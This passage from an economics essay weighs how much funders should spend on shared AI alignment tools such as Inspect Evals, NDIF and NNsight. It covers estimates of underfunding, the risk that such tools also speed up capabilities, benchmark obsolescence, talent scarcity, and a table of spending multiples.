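*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's paper to argue that spending on AI safety should be more than 1,000 times higher (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The post converts 1 to 8 percent of American output to $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8 percent would be about $2.3 trillion. Jones's figure covers everything that might reduce the risk, which could include security and inspections as well as research. Applying the same multiple to shared tools assumes that each kind of spending should grow in the same proportion.

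Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call underinvestment in alignment research "colossal." They calculate that even at very low estimates of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. That figure is the value of eliminating the risk with certainty, so it justifies spending on research only if research can reduce the risk enough. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the interests of distant generations.

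The largest unknown is how much safety the money buys. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on more capable models. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of national output lowers the risk by only a quarter. Both results follow from assumed effects of safety work, which neither author could measure.

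### Tools that also make AI more capable

A library for inspecting a model's internal workings can help a researcher find out why the model deceives people, or help an engineer find and fix the cause of its failures at arithmetic.

Some people count this as a cost. *When is AI safety research harmful* raises the possibility that safety research leads companies to deploy an unsafe system sooner. Funders cannot easily avoid paying for such research. According to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), there is no accepted way to tell which research on models' internal workings helps safety more than capabilities, and funders choose alignment projects without measuring the difference.

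Others count the same effect as a benefit. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that alignment research helps companies stay competitive. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls an approach an "alignment windfall" if it benefits a company in the short term and the public in the long term. If such approaches are common, companies will themselves pay for many of the tools. The tools would then be more valuable, but the case for subsidizing them would be weaker.

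Gan's model separates two kinds of danger from capable AI. One grows with each month that people use an AI system, and the other comes with each step to a more capable system. A tool that speeds up progress shortens the time spent at each level of capability, which reduces the first danger. Speed does not directly change the danger from each step, but it leaves researchers less time to learn how to make the next system safe. Faster progress could therefore raise or lower the total risk, depending on how quickly safety research advances.

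The choice between these views can matter more than everything else in the calculation. Suppose another dollar spent on a tool brings $4 of benefit through safer systems and also makes more capable AI arrive sooner. If the earlier arrival costs society $3, k is 1 and spending is already at the right level. If the earlier arrival instead benefits society by $3, k is 7.

Owners could try to admit only safety researchers. *What research commons can learn from UBI* proposes giving researchers computing power, data and models without grant applications. One reader objected that almost all of these resources would go to projects the funder would not approve of, and the author then accepted limits on the type of work. NDIF could enforce such limits because users need its processors, but NNsight could not because anyone can copy its code.

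### Obsolete tools and cheaper code

The value of a tool depends on how long it stays useful. If the benefits of firms' research shrank by half each year instead of by 15 percent, a dollar spent on it would return only $1.05 to society instead of $2.89, at a 5 percent discount rate.

Benchmarks become obsolete as models improve. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question is most informative when its difficulty matches what the best models can do. Once all the leading models answer it correctly, it no longer distinguishes between them. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a language test on which models surpassed human performance within 18 months of its introduction. New questions have to be harder, and few experts can write them, so the cost of replacing old ones rises faster and faster. A funder would therefore have to spend more each year to keep measuring progress equally well.

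Benchmark questions also lose value when they end up in the text companies use to train models, because a model may then have memorized the answers. David observed that data often become more accurate with use, but a benchmark can become less useful as people share it. Free access to everything is therefore not the best policy for benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting the questions still in use and being open about the procedures.

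Computing facilities need continuing support too. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns that shared resources could become "plentiful but obsolete" after a one-time purchase of chips.

AI systems that write code make software tools cheaper to build. Gan, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to write the simulation code for the 2026 paper and then checked all the output. There appears to be no published estimate of how much AI coding help has lowered the cost of alignment tools.

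Cheaper code can make shared tools a better use of money while reducing how much money they need. In the earlier example, a free program that 50 laboratories use cost 100 to write, and losing it would cost the laboratories 2,200. If AI cuts the cost of writing it to 20, every laboratory could write its own, so losing the shared copy would cost them at most 1,000 in total. The benefit per dollar rises from 22 to as much as 50, and the funder spends 20 instead of 100. Cheaper code does less to reduce the cost of the manual checks that a library like Inspect Evals requires, and it does not lower the price of NDIF's processors.

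### Are skilled people scarcer than money?

*From a grants economy to a gifts economy* argues that AI safety could not use a large increase in funding because "we don't have the talent or ideas to leverage it." *We're building grantmaking.ai* expects billions of dollars to flow into the field and says the field has too few people to choose good grants. Its authors are building a service to help with grantmaking, so they have a reason to stress the problem. But if both pieces are right, a much larger budget would mostly raise pay, as Goolsbee's findings on scientists' wages suggest, or fund weaker projects.

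This objection is stronger against more grants than against more tools, because a tool can save researchers' time. Suppose 100 researchers each spend 10 percent of their time on engineering, and a shared tool could halve that. The tool would free the equivalent of 5 researchers. The field would gain the work of 2 researchers if building and maintaining the tool took 3 equally skilled people, but lose the work of 1 if it took 6.

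Tool builders may not be in the shortest supply. Degen (2026) argues in *What open source tooling does AI safety research need* that many newcomers cannot find a mentor or a training place but could build useful software. They often do not know what the field needs, so Degen began surveying experienced researchers. Someone experienced would still have to review the newcomers' code, as the maintainers of Inspect Evals found with volunteers.

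### From 1.2 to 100 times present spending

By the formula derived earlier, the best level of spending is k^(1/η) times the present level, where η measures how quickly the benefit of the next dollar falls as spending rises. We have no measured value of k or η for alignment infrastructure, so the table uses three illustrative values of each.

| Benefit of the next dollar (k) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
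|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

A k of 1.5 might describe a field where funders already pay for most of the good projects. A k of 4 is the ratio for listed companies, used without adjustment. A k of 10 would fit the company that could lose only a tenth of what society would lose from its accident, if nobody else paid for safety research.

The largest multiple is about 80 times the smallest. For Inspect Evals, whose maintainers wanted £360,000 a year, the table would justify anything from about £440,000 to £36 million. The upper figure is more than the Alignment Project's entire £27 million. Even if we knew that k was 10, the multiple could be anywhere from 3 to 100. The table also can't show that these tools are underfunded, because every row assumes that k is above 1. When all the costs are counted, k is below 1 in Jones's baseline.

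A modest increase is easier to defend than any particular multiple. Doubling present spending returns more than it costs in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, where k is 1.5 and η is 2, each extra dollar returns 75 cents. Quadrupling is riskier because, if k is 1.5, it loses money in two of the three cases and breaks even in the other.

Funders could narrow the range with experiments. If NDIF had more suitable applicants than it could serve, it could choose by lottery and compare how much research the winners and losers completed. This would show what access adds, including whether the losers found another way to do the same work. Asking both groups what they worked on would show how much of the benefit goes to capabilities research.

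To estimate η, a funder could pay for different amounts of maintenance on randomly chosen groups of tests. Suppose doubling the hours of maintenance raises the time users save by 40 percent. If total benefits are proportional to spending raised to the power 1 − η, then 2^(1−η) is 1.4, and η is about 0.5. The experiment would have to run long enough to include the changes in models and software that make tests obsolete.

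Nobody can run such an experiment on the chance of a catastrophe. But a funder with a set alignment budget can choose between tools and other research without knowing what lower risk is worth. If a dollar spent on tools leads to 1.5 times as much useful alignment research as a dollar spent on new projects, and the side effects on capabilities are similar, moving money to tools is worthwhile. Furman and Stern made this kind of comparison for cell lines, using cost per citation. In a survey due to close on September 1, 2026, Degen asked researchers which tools they lacked and which experiments they could not run. The answers could help a funder choose which tools to test first.
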